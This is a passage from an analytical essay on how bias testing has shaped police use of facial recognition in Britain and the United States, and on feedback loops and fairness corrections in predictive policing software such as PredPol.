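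The police had known about the bias for more than a year when the Home Office published these results. Wilding and Boffey reconstruct what happened from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the following month the council reversed the change.

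It is hard to tell from those two percentages how much the higher threshold hurt investigations, because some of the lost matches were false positives, which the change was meant to remove. On the laboratory's sharp photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99 to 92 per cent. But real CCTV images are worse, and a blurred picture of the right person can easily score too low, so detectives probably lost many true matches as well. Judging the change would require separate counts of the true and false matches lost.

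The police had a serious case for going back. A detective trying to identify a rapist would rather sift through a list with wrong faces on it than have no list. A trained operator and an investigating officer both check the candidates, and the police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many innocent people officers have questioned because of them. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

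The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the gap in false positives was large and statistically significant.

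The police applied a bias fix for about a month, dropped it because it reduced the number of leads, and kept searching. They were not required to close the gap to use the system. Newer software might have narrowed the gap without losing so many leads. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and the company says its upgrades have "significantly minimized bias", in the words of Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

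### What the replacement's test found

On 4 December 2025, the Home Office published the Cognitec results and a second test, of an algorithm it had bought from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. It opened its consultation on a legal framework for police to use facial recognition at greater scale the same day.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and returned no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not. Because it made no errors in that range, error rates did not differ between groups. Outside that range, error rates do differ between groups, as the false positive rates in the table show.

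| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia, 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With Idemia's algorithm set to a threshold of 2010, the differences by age were statistically significant, but those by ethnicity and sex were not. At a much higher threshold of 7727, the algorithm missed nearly 10 per cent of Black women and 5 per cent of Black men, a statistically significant difference. Idemia's algorithm is still clearly better than the Cognitec software it replaced. It gave Black people false positives at most about twice as often as white people, compared with more than a hundred times as often for Cognitec's.

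The claim is also limited to the photographs in the test, which were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality, so police may have to adjust the threshold. If a poor CCTV still of the right person scores below 3052, police can find the match only by lowering the threshold below the range in which the algorithm was perfect.

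The size of the database matters too. Suppose the algorithm gives a false positive in 1 of every 10,000 searches of a database of 180,000 faces. The test would more likely than not have found no false positives. But the national database is about a hundred times as large, so if false positives rise in proportion, the rate there would be about 1 in 100. The laboratory's result is compatible with a real gap at that scale, but isn't evidence of one.

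Officials described the result with varying care. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that there are settings with no significant variation between groups. *Police* (Jones, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, says that the system "can be used with no statistically significant bias". A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning the settings. The omission matters because the Home Office says that policing can consider later changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy", and the decision to undo the last fix was such a change.

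Police and crime commissioners, elected to oversee police forces, were angry at how the bias had come to light. They said policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the manual checks on matches work.

### Croydon and the High Court

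Police forces gained more camera vans in 2026, and the Metropolitan Police completed their pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon. The force says the pilot led to an arrest every 35 minutes. With just over 170 arrests in all, that implies the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, so they have not so far scanned constantly. But fixed cameras don't have to leave at the end of a shift as a van does, so the police can run them for longer whenever they have officers to respond. The pilot's low error rate helps the force argue for longer use.

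Meanwhile the Metropolitan Police were defending their policy in court. Shaun Thompson, the volunteer held outside London Bridge station, had sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Brothers often look alike, so this false positive is weak evidence of racial bias. But the officers provided little of the safeguard that the police describe, since they doubted the match and still threatened Thompson with arrest.

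Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how the case changed the policy it challenged. Eleven days after the claim was filed, the Metropolitan Police asked for a delay while it reviewed the policy, which it had already decided in March to do. It accepted that some passages might seem to allow more than it intended. The force published a new policy in September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The lawsuit continued against the new policy.

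By then the claimants had narrowed their case. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to deploy the cameras, but did not claim that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle, disproportionate or in breach of the equality duty. They lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges were satisfied because the policy allows only three uses: in hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise a deployment and consider whether it might deter people from lawful protest.

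Dan Squires and Aidan Wills, two of the barristers for Thompson and Carlo, had won an equality claim for Bridges but did not bring one this time. The 2023 test may be the reason, since a force that has hired a national laboratory is much harder to accuse of failing to inquire into bias. The choice of arguments may also reflect the other results in Bridges, who had won on officers' discretion and lost on proportionality. That made discretion an obvious argument to try again and gave the barristers a reason to avoid proportionality.

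Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The main one is whether scanning millions of people a year is proportionate. Neither judgment decides this. In Bridges the court weighed the effect on one man, and in the later case the judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the cameras.

### The planned law

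The government responded to its consultation in November 2026. It plans to require independent bias testing, add a rule on proportionality and create a watchdog. It also announced the rollout of the Idemia algorithm.

Ministers can fairly say that safeguards have tightened as use has grown. In 2017 a police force could start scanning crowds without testing its software for bias and with only loose rules on watchlists and locations. Courts, campaigners and the laboratory have since made forces publish stricter policies and measure their software. The planned rule on proportionality addresses harm from the technology's use, which no bias test can do. DIGIT reported that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". If she is even partly right, a country that keeps the technology and regulates it properly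 does better than one that bans it.

Campaigners still have reasons to be wary. In *Facial recognition policing*, Dadge argues that accuracy is one of many issues, which include how the police work with private suppliers. The planned law would address Stone's complaint that Parliament had never debated live facial recognition, but it would also give the cameras a firmer legal footing than they have ever had.

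The duty to test for bias is also limited because police can change the threshold after the test. The duty alone would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because police chiefs already had the laboratory's findings when they lowered the threshold again. To prevent a repeat, the law or the watchdog would have to require police to keep the settings that passed.

### How much of the growth the tests explain

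The bias test probably brought the cameras back sooner in South Wales. The force had stopped using them after a court faulted it for not properly checking for bias, and it needed an answer before it could safely restart. In London, the test more likely protected an expansion that had other causes. Without it, every new deployment would have been open to the same legal challenge that Bridges won. But the test cannot explain why the London force went from six van deployments in the first months after receiving the written results to hundreds two years later. Ministers' crime targets, the arrests and the low cost of scanning more faces explain that increase better.

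If Mansfield had found a significant gap at 0.60, the police could have moved to 0.64, as the Metropolitan Police did anyway, and accepted more misses. They would have made fewer arrests and perhaps lost some months, as later happened in Essex. The programme would have ended only if every usable setting had failed.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal rejected the claim that the cameras were disproportionate. Its ruling on that point had nothing to do with bias, but it may have done the most to move the argument from whether to use the cameras to how widely. It left opponents to argue about rules and testing, and police could improve both. Thompson and Carlo were still arguing about the rules in 2026.

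The national database is the strongest evidence that police use of facial recognition did not simply depend on a test showing no bias. After police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, searches became more cautious for only about a month. If use had depended on such a test, searches should have stopped or at least remained more cautious.

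## American laws that make equal accuracy a condition for facial recognition

British police chiefs could drop a bias fix after a month because no law required them to keep it. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it. In 2022 the state passed a law that let police use the technology only if the software had scored well in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups.

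Virginia looks like the best American example of equal accuracy turning a ban on facial recognition into permission to use it. But the state's police departments hardly used that permission, which expired in July 2026. Officials who loosened bans elsewhere mostly talked about crime, and the federal government has expanded face scanning to enforce immigration law.

### From a ban to a benchmark

Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and covered local and campus police, but not the State Police. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that several lawmakers had seen it as a temporary measure while they evaluated the technology. Lawmakers voted to replace the ban after eight months.

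Crime seems to have strongly influenced Virginia's legislators. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), recent murders in Northern Virginia "loomed large" in the debate. The trade group favoured the bill and may have picked the arguments it liked, but most members of both parties voted for the bill, as did every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored it, rejected calls to make police get a warrant for each search. He said Fairfax County had used the technology more than 12,000 times and the courts could not handle that many requests (Pope, *Despite some opposition facial recognition measure moves forward*, 2022).

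Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, opposed the bill. She cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for shoplifting after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to grainy footage from a watch shop. Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, thought the bill was not restrictive enough.

Better test results may have helped Virginia's bill pass. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reports that recent studies had "eased lawmakers' reservations" about the technology. One of those studies, a Department of Homeland Security test that found little variation in accuracy by skin tone or gender, came out in April 2022. It cannot explain the vote, because the legislature had passed the bill on 10 March, but NIST's earlier results might.

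Surovell said lobbyists had also come better prepared than the year before. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate behind the ban, thought the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country. If she was right, vendors saw an accuracy standard as a way back into the market. That would fit Powles and Nissenbaum's suspicion that companies concede the problem of bias because engineers can work on it.

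### What the 98 per cent measures

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) required an algorithm to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives within one or more datasets" relevant to its use, as reported by NIST's testing programme. The algorithm also had to show "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender".

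A true positive is a correct match, so the 98 per cent requirement limits misses but not false positives. Yet NIST had found larger gaps between groups in false positives than in misses, and a false positive led to Williams's arrest. The Cognitec software in Britain's national police database would probably have met the requirement despite its wide gap in false positives, because it almost always found the right person in good photographs.

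The second condition could have caught a gap like that, but only if officials applied it to false positives, and the act doesn't put a number on "minimal". Software can also score 98 per cent overall while doing much worse for one group. If a group makes up a tenth of the photographs, software that recognises everybody else could miss a fifth of that group and still score 98 per cent. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for police and prosecutors, describes the standard as 98 per cent "across all demographic groups", which would be a much stricter rule than the one in the act.

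State purchasing officials turned the standard into a list of approved algorithms. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) accepts an algorithm that scores 98 per cent on five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or on three of its one-to-many datasets. Detectives who search a database need one-to-many software, but an algorithm could qualify through one-to-one tests, which involve no database, even though the risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. The one-to-many scores also leave out false positives, because the directive uses results for the top-ranked candidate with the threshold set at zero, so the software always returns a candidate.

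The Security Industry Association defends NIST's testing programme as the world standard, citing its use of photographs of varying quality and databases of up to 12 million images. This partly answers the complaint that the tests are unrealistic, but the association also acknowledged that NIST did not design the programme to certify an accuracy standard. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) pointed out that developers volunteer for the tests and that the results come from a laboratory, not police work.

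Virginia's June 2025 list included two algorithms from Corsight, whose cameras Essex Police stopped using that August. The two decisions are compatible because Essex ran the software on live video and may have had a different version. But someone reading the Virginia list would not have learned that a product from an approved developer could perform poorly on a street.

The purchasing officials warned that fair outcomes also depend on skilled examiners, strict adherence to policy and sound investigation. Os Keyes, who co-wrote *A Mulching Proposal*, compared checking the algorithm to tackling police brutality "by checking the gun isn't racist", when the real problem is the person holding it, though Keyes granted that the check was better than nothing. Other parts of the act addressed some of these concerns by limiting what police could do. They could use the software only for 14 listed purposes,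 could not track an identified person through public places in real time, and could not cite a match when applying for a warrant. An operator who broke the rules committed a misdemeanour.

The list of purposes, though, let police search for anyone they reasonably suspected of a crime, however minor. Detroit, whose police arrested Williams, now allows searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the city's police ran nine searches in a year, one of which produced a lead. All nine were for Black males, so the racial disparity was as large as it could be, but very few people were affected. Virginia's benchmark could not have kept that number low, because it does not limit how many searches police run.

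### A permission that police hardly used

Virginia's lawmakers ordered a study of how police used the technology under the new law. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. Surprised, the department surveyed 199 local and campus forces. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 confirmed they had not used it. Two of the other three had withheld their data to protect investigations, and one did not know it had to report. The State Police reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their software in March 2024.

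Some of the 45 forces without a usable answer may have been running searches. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that passing a bias test leads to wide use. Passing can remove a legal obstacle, but a small-town police force with no budget still won't buy the software. Most of the forces, 132, had never considered the technology. When asked why, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 had no particular reason and 37 lacked the staff. Only eight blamed the state's policy or reporting rules.

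Virginia lawmakers had also asked for an analysis of accuracy in real investigations, broken down by demographic group. The department could not provide one because it had no searches to analyse, so the state never learned whether software that passed the benchmark was equally accurate for all groups in practice.

The act's provisions expired on 1 July 2026, the end date it had set. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the 2021 wording back in force for campus police, who again need express permission from the legislature. The section on the State Police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was due to lapse on the same day. The 2021 ban had never covered that force, so the expiry would remove both the accuracy test and the bar on real-time tracking.

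### Washington State: testing in real conditions

The Washington State Legislature's *An act relating to the use of facial recognition services* (2020) puts more weight on how a system performs when an agency uses it. The law requires state and local agencies to publish an accountability report, test the system in operation, train its users and provide "meaningful human review". The law firm Honigman explains that vendors must also allow independent tests of their software for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. An operational test can reveal the effects of bad lighting and poor cameras, which a laboratory score may not reflect.

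Microsoft backed Washington's law, and its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who expected the law to "accelerate market forces to address the risk of bias". That hope is reasonable, since a vendor has more reason to fix its product when its rivals can all be tested. The law would also suit a large company that can afford the testing.

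The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the law, for roughly opposite reasons. The ACLU had supported a moratorium, during which affected communities would decide "if, and not just how" agencies should use the technology. It argued that rules backed by technology companies "threaten to legitimize" the expansion of face surveillance. When the governor signed the law, the ACLU objected in its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* that the law permitted agencies to keep using a racially biased technology.

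The ACLU branch was worried about the same shift that Walsh would later describe, from asking whether to use facial recognition to asking how to use it. But the sheriffs' opposition suggests that Washington's law also burdened police. Virginia's act lifted a ban, whereas Washington's added conditions to agencies' existing use of the technology. Washington's law allowed more than the moratorium the ACLU wanted, but it restricted police more than having no law would have. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that Washington also requires a warrant or court order for some uses, such as continuous surveillance, a limit that an accuracy test would not have imposed.

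Washington's legislature wanted a task force to study the technology's "potential abuses and threats" as well as its accuracy. Governor Jay Inslee vetoed the task force because the budget contained no money for it, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law*. His veto left the duty to test for bias in place but removed the body that might have examined harms from accurate software.

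### Why cities loosened their bans

About two dozen American states and localities restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, partly because of studies of racial bias and partly because police had used the software to identify and arrest people from footage of racial justice protests. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance cited both racial injustice and the threat of continuous government monitoring. An algorithm that was equally accurate across races might have answered the complaint about bias, but not the objections to using it on protesters or for continuous monitoring.

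New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. Homicide reports there then rose by 67 per cent over two years, and the police superintendent said officers needed every possible tool. In July 2022 the council reversed course, voting 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches when they investigate violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition* says that the council rejected claims that the algorithms were biased and that they stripped people of anonymity in a crowd. Improved test results may have made the claim of bias easier to dismiss, but they had no bearing on the loss of anonymity.

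Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that police had used facial recognition for years while the city did not allow it. After the 2022 vote to repeal the ban, a private camera network called Project NOLA sent officers live alerts when it recognised someone. An ACLU official told Michigan Public (2025) that the 2022 ordinance did not permit live recognition by an outside organisation. A council member proposed an ordinance on the subject but withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement.

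Other places made smaller changes. Vermont banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, but the ban turned out to cover software for examining seized evidence of child sexual abuse, so the state exempted that software a year later. California's 2019 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was set to expire on 1 January 2023. By 2022, police were resisting a campaign to make it permanent, and news about shop thefts had caught lawmakers' attention. Not every ban weakened, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed Vermont, Boston and Portland, Oregon, among the places with strict limits.

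Officials in these places could have made the same changes even if no algorithm had improved. A nervous council member can cite a vendor's good test results to constituents, which matters when a vote is close. But the timing of the reversals is more closely tied to crime and practical problems than to any bias fix.

### Companies that withdrew, and one that claimed zero bias

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop, or not start, selling facial recognition to American police. The Atlanta Fed's blog attributed these decisions to reports of bias. According to MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State, the companies said they wanted to push the federal government to regulate the technology. IBM, which left the general-purpose facial recognition business, also objected to mass surveillance. Amazon announced a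 one-year pause and in 2021 extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would wait for a national law grounded in human rights.

None of the three promised to return once its error rates were equal. Congress was still only considering bills in May 2026, so Microsoft's condition remained unmet. Police still had suppliers, because companies such as Idemia and Clearview AI stayed in the market.

Another case at Microsoft runs against Walsh's warning. After *Gender Shades*, the best-known bias audit, the company nearly closed the gap in its software for guessing a person's sex. In 2022 it nevertheless retired or limited features that guess a person's gender, age or emotional state, according to the Congressional Research Service.

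IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold facial recognition software for home security systems and claimed that it had zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no evidence for this. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. NIST's results also undermined the company's claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

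IntelliVision settled, and the FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order forbids the company to misrepresent how its software performs on different groups, or to make any claim about bias without "competent and reliable testing". It therefore protects buyers from false claims of equal accuracy. If IntelliVision improved its software and tested it properly, it could advertise the result, and the order would not limit who bought the software or how they used it.

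A year earlier the FTC had gone further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to consumers. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years, and adopting a better algorithm would not shorten the ban.

### Airports, immigration and federal bias rules

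American travellers encounter facial recognition mostly at airports. At the border, officials compare a live photograph with a passport picture or a gallery of travellers they expect that day. A rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 expanded these checks to all non-citizens who enter or leave the country by air, sea or land. Citizens may opt out. The Congressional Research Service reports that border officials may keep a citizen's picture for up to 12 hours and a non-citizen's for up to 75 years. Making the software equally accurate for citizens and non-citizens would not change these time limits.

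The Department of Homeland Security has funded some of the more realistic tests of such systems, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights called its approach a promising model. A 2023 study of 158 systems found that 99 per cent gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. This can be consistent with the department's 2022 finding that accuracy varied little, because a lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the threshold. A 2025 study examined face detection, the step before matching. A fair matching algorithm doesn't help a traveller whose face the software fails to detect. In certain realistic conditions, some systems built on older, openly available methods detected 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned people and about 76 per cent of darker-skinned people.

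Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the technology outside airports. Its agents photograph people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which sends the pictures to the same matching service that checks travellers. Agents do not have to offer people the chance to refuse, and ICE keeps each photograph for 15 years. In a Minnesota lawsuit, a US citizen alleges that agents detained him after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

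The move from departure gates to the street shows that facial recognition acceptable in one place may not be acceptable in another. At a gate, the lighting is good, the list of expected passengers is short, and a traveller whom the software fails to recognise can show a passport. An agent on the street has no passenger list, and an error may put someone in detention. A low error rate at the gate is therefore weak evidence of how often the software will make errors on the street.

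People also disagree about more than accuracy. A reliable app could help citizens whom agents have already stopped by clearing them in seconds. It would also identify people without legal status more reliably, and whether that is a benefit depends on one's view of immigration enforcement, not on whether the app's error rates are equal across groups.

Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies, an app that checks a person's immigration status by face. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local forces already had access by June.

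Federal rules on bias, by contrast, loosened in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Homeland Security released update report on use of face recognition* records that in January, four days before President Biden left office, the department published a report saying all its uses of facial recognition must be rigorously tested to prevent bias. White House guidance from 2024 had also told agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights. Its April 2025 replacement still requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, but drops that separate instruction.

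Federal use grew while at least one federal requirement for bias checks became weaker. This counts against the claim that closing the accuracy gap drives wider use, since an administration that wanted to scan more faces did not first need to show that the scans were fair. The Facial Recognition Act, a bill before Congress, would require annual NIST tests of accuracy and bias for systems used by law enforcement. Such tests would be a new restraint on ICE's app, and people whom the software might otherwise misidentify would have good reason to want them.

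## Predictive policing and the attempts to make it fair

Annual tests work for facial recognition because the testers know who is in each photograph. Testers of crime-forecasting software have no complete record of crime to check forecasts against, because police records leave out crimes nobody reported. Some offences, such as drug possession, mostly enter the records when an officer goes looking for them. An auditor can count how often forecasts match recorded crime, but if the records overstate crime in one neighbourhood, forecasts that repeat the error will look accurate there.

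Nobody can directly measure the gap in error rates between groups, so researchers have studied where the software sends patrols and whom officers arrest. They have proposed ways to make the forecasts fairer, but cities have mostly adopted and dropped the software for reasons other than these proposals.

### How a forecast can confirm itself

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey estimated drug use without relying on police data. They applied the survey to a simulated population with the city's demographic make-up to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

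Lum and Isaac then ran Oakland's drug records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and assumes that each crime, like a tremor, temporarily raises the risk of more nearby. For every day of 2011, it selected places for extra patrols. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to live in those places, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

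So far the algorithm had only repeated the pattern in the records. But officers who patrol a place may find more crime there, which adds to the records and raises the next forecast. To simulate this, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The forecasts concentrated more and more on the places the algorithm had already chosen.

The 20 per cent was an assumption, and the survey located drug users at home, while police may arrest them elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the loop would develop even if the first batch of data were representative. PredPol had a better answer, which its chief executive, Brian MacDonald,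 gave in KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* He said the company never used arrests and never forecast drug crime, only crimes with "a clear victim", such as burglary and car theft.

How much that matters can be worked out from a model in Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer covers two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With n_A and n_B balls of each colour, and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

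n_A × λ_A ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

Suppose the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The rates cancel out, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the next new ball will be red. The records then seem to confirm that area A has 60 per cent of the crime, and the officer never learns that the two areas have equal crime rates. If the rates differ even slightly, for example 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually patrols only B.

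Victims, however, call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If their reports carry the same weight as the crimes officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A, which has 47.6 per cent of the crime, 46.4 per cent of the patrols. In this model, relying on victims' reports removes most of the problem, as MacDonald's answer implies. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data.

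The model also assumes that people report crime equally readily everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate. A 2012 US government study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report a crime. Predictions based on victims' reports could therefore lead police to send too few patrols to a poor district in one country and too many in another.

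### Two ways to correct a forecast

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before they reach the software. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A and 10 per cent in B, and the crime rates are equal, about 90 of every 100 crimes the officer discovers will be in A. The filter discards 90 per cent of A's discovered crimes and 10 per cent of B's, leaving about nine from each. In simulations, this kept PredPol's forecasts close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

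The filter corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they make arrests for cannabis in A and ignore it in B, the filtered records will still exaggerate A's share of the crime. Patrols that match crime perfectly can also police some racial groups much more heavily than others.

Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, aimed for equal patrols instead. Two of the team, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, were co-founders of PredPol. Developers normally fit this kind of model by choosing the settings that make past crimes most probable. The 2018 paper subtracts a penalty:

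score = fit to past crimes − χ × F

F is the sum of the squared differences between groups in patrols per head, and χ determines how much equality counts. When χ is zero, race is not used to evaluate the model's settings.

The researchers fitted both versions of the model to crime in Indianapolis in 2012 and tested them on 2013. Without the penalty, the 50 daily hotspots would have given Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per head as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. With the penalty, the levels were close to even for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents would still have received 20 to 35 per cent more patrols for assault and burglary. The penalty also made the model less accurate. On an index where random guessing scores 1, the version with the penalty scored between 6 and a little over 15, and the version without it scored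 30 to 250 per cent higher, depending on the crime.

The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the index counts recorded crimes. If the records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, some of that loss comes from removing the bias. If the records are right, equal patrols take officers away from people who are being robbed. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave the choice to people who know the city and its data.

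The criminologist Andrew Wheeler found a similar trade-off with a different method. In *New preprint* (2018), perfect equality reduces a hypothetical figure of 30 crimes to 17. Wheeler thought that, at best, a police department could realistically say its forecasts would not make existing racial disparities worse. A police chief could use that claim to defend buying the software, even if the existing disparities were large.

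PredPol did not adopt its founders' fix. MacDonald told The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, that the fairer version would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". This is a serious concern, and the researchers had raised it themselves. But the company did not share the study with its police customers, who might have wanted to decide for their own cities.

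### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

PredPol's defenders had evidence from real patrols as well as simulations. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police gave officers a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. PredPol's algorithm drew the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew them on the others. The officers did not know which method had produced their map.

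In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the boxes for police to patrol with arrests on days when it did not. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, and total arrests in each division were level or slightly lower when the algorithm was used. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but more crime occurred in those boxes, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower.

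This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests in these divisions noticeably more skewed than an analyst's maps did, but it can't show that either was fair. If officers already arrested too many Latino people, an algorithm that left the proportions unchanged would pass this test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also did not look at where patrols concentrate after long use, when a feedback loop would have had time to develop.

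The comparison with analysts is still the right one for a city that will send out patrols anyway. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some runs the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and the records, so finding no bias in Los Angeles would have been weak evidence about Baltimore.

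### Where the boxes fell, and how often they were right

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had made for 38 American police forces and left on an unsecured server. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven.

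These figures measure exposure, not error, since the targeted areas may have had more crime. They also describe recommendations, which officers could ignore. In the 11 places that released arrest data, arrest rates in the marked areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. This slightly eases concerns about harm, but it also considerably weakens the claim that the software directed police work.

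Of the 38 police forces, only the one in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth of data on where its officers had been. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the crimes reported in those places during the same shifts and found fewer than 100 matches. The match rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries. The software made about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day, so most of the forecasts were bound to be wrong.

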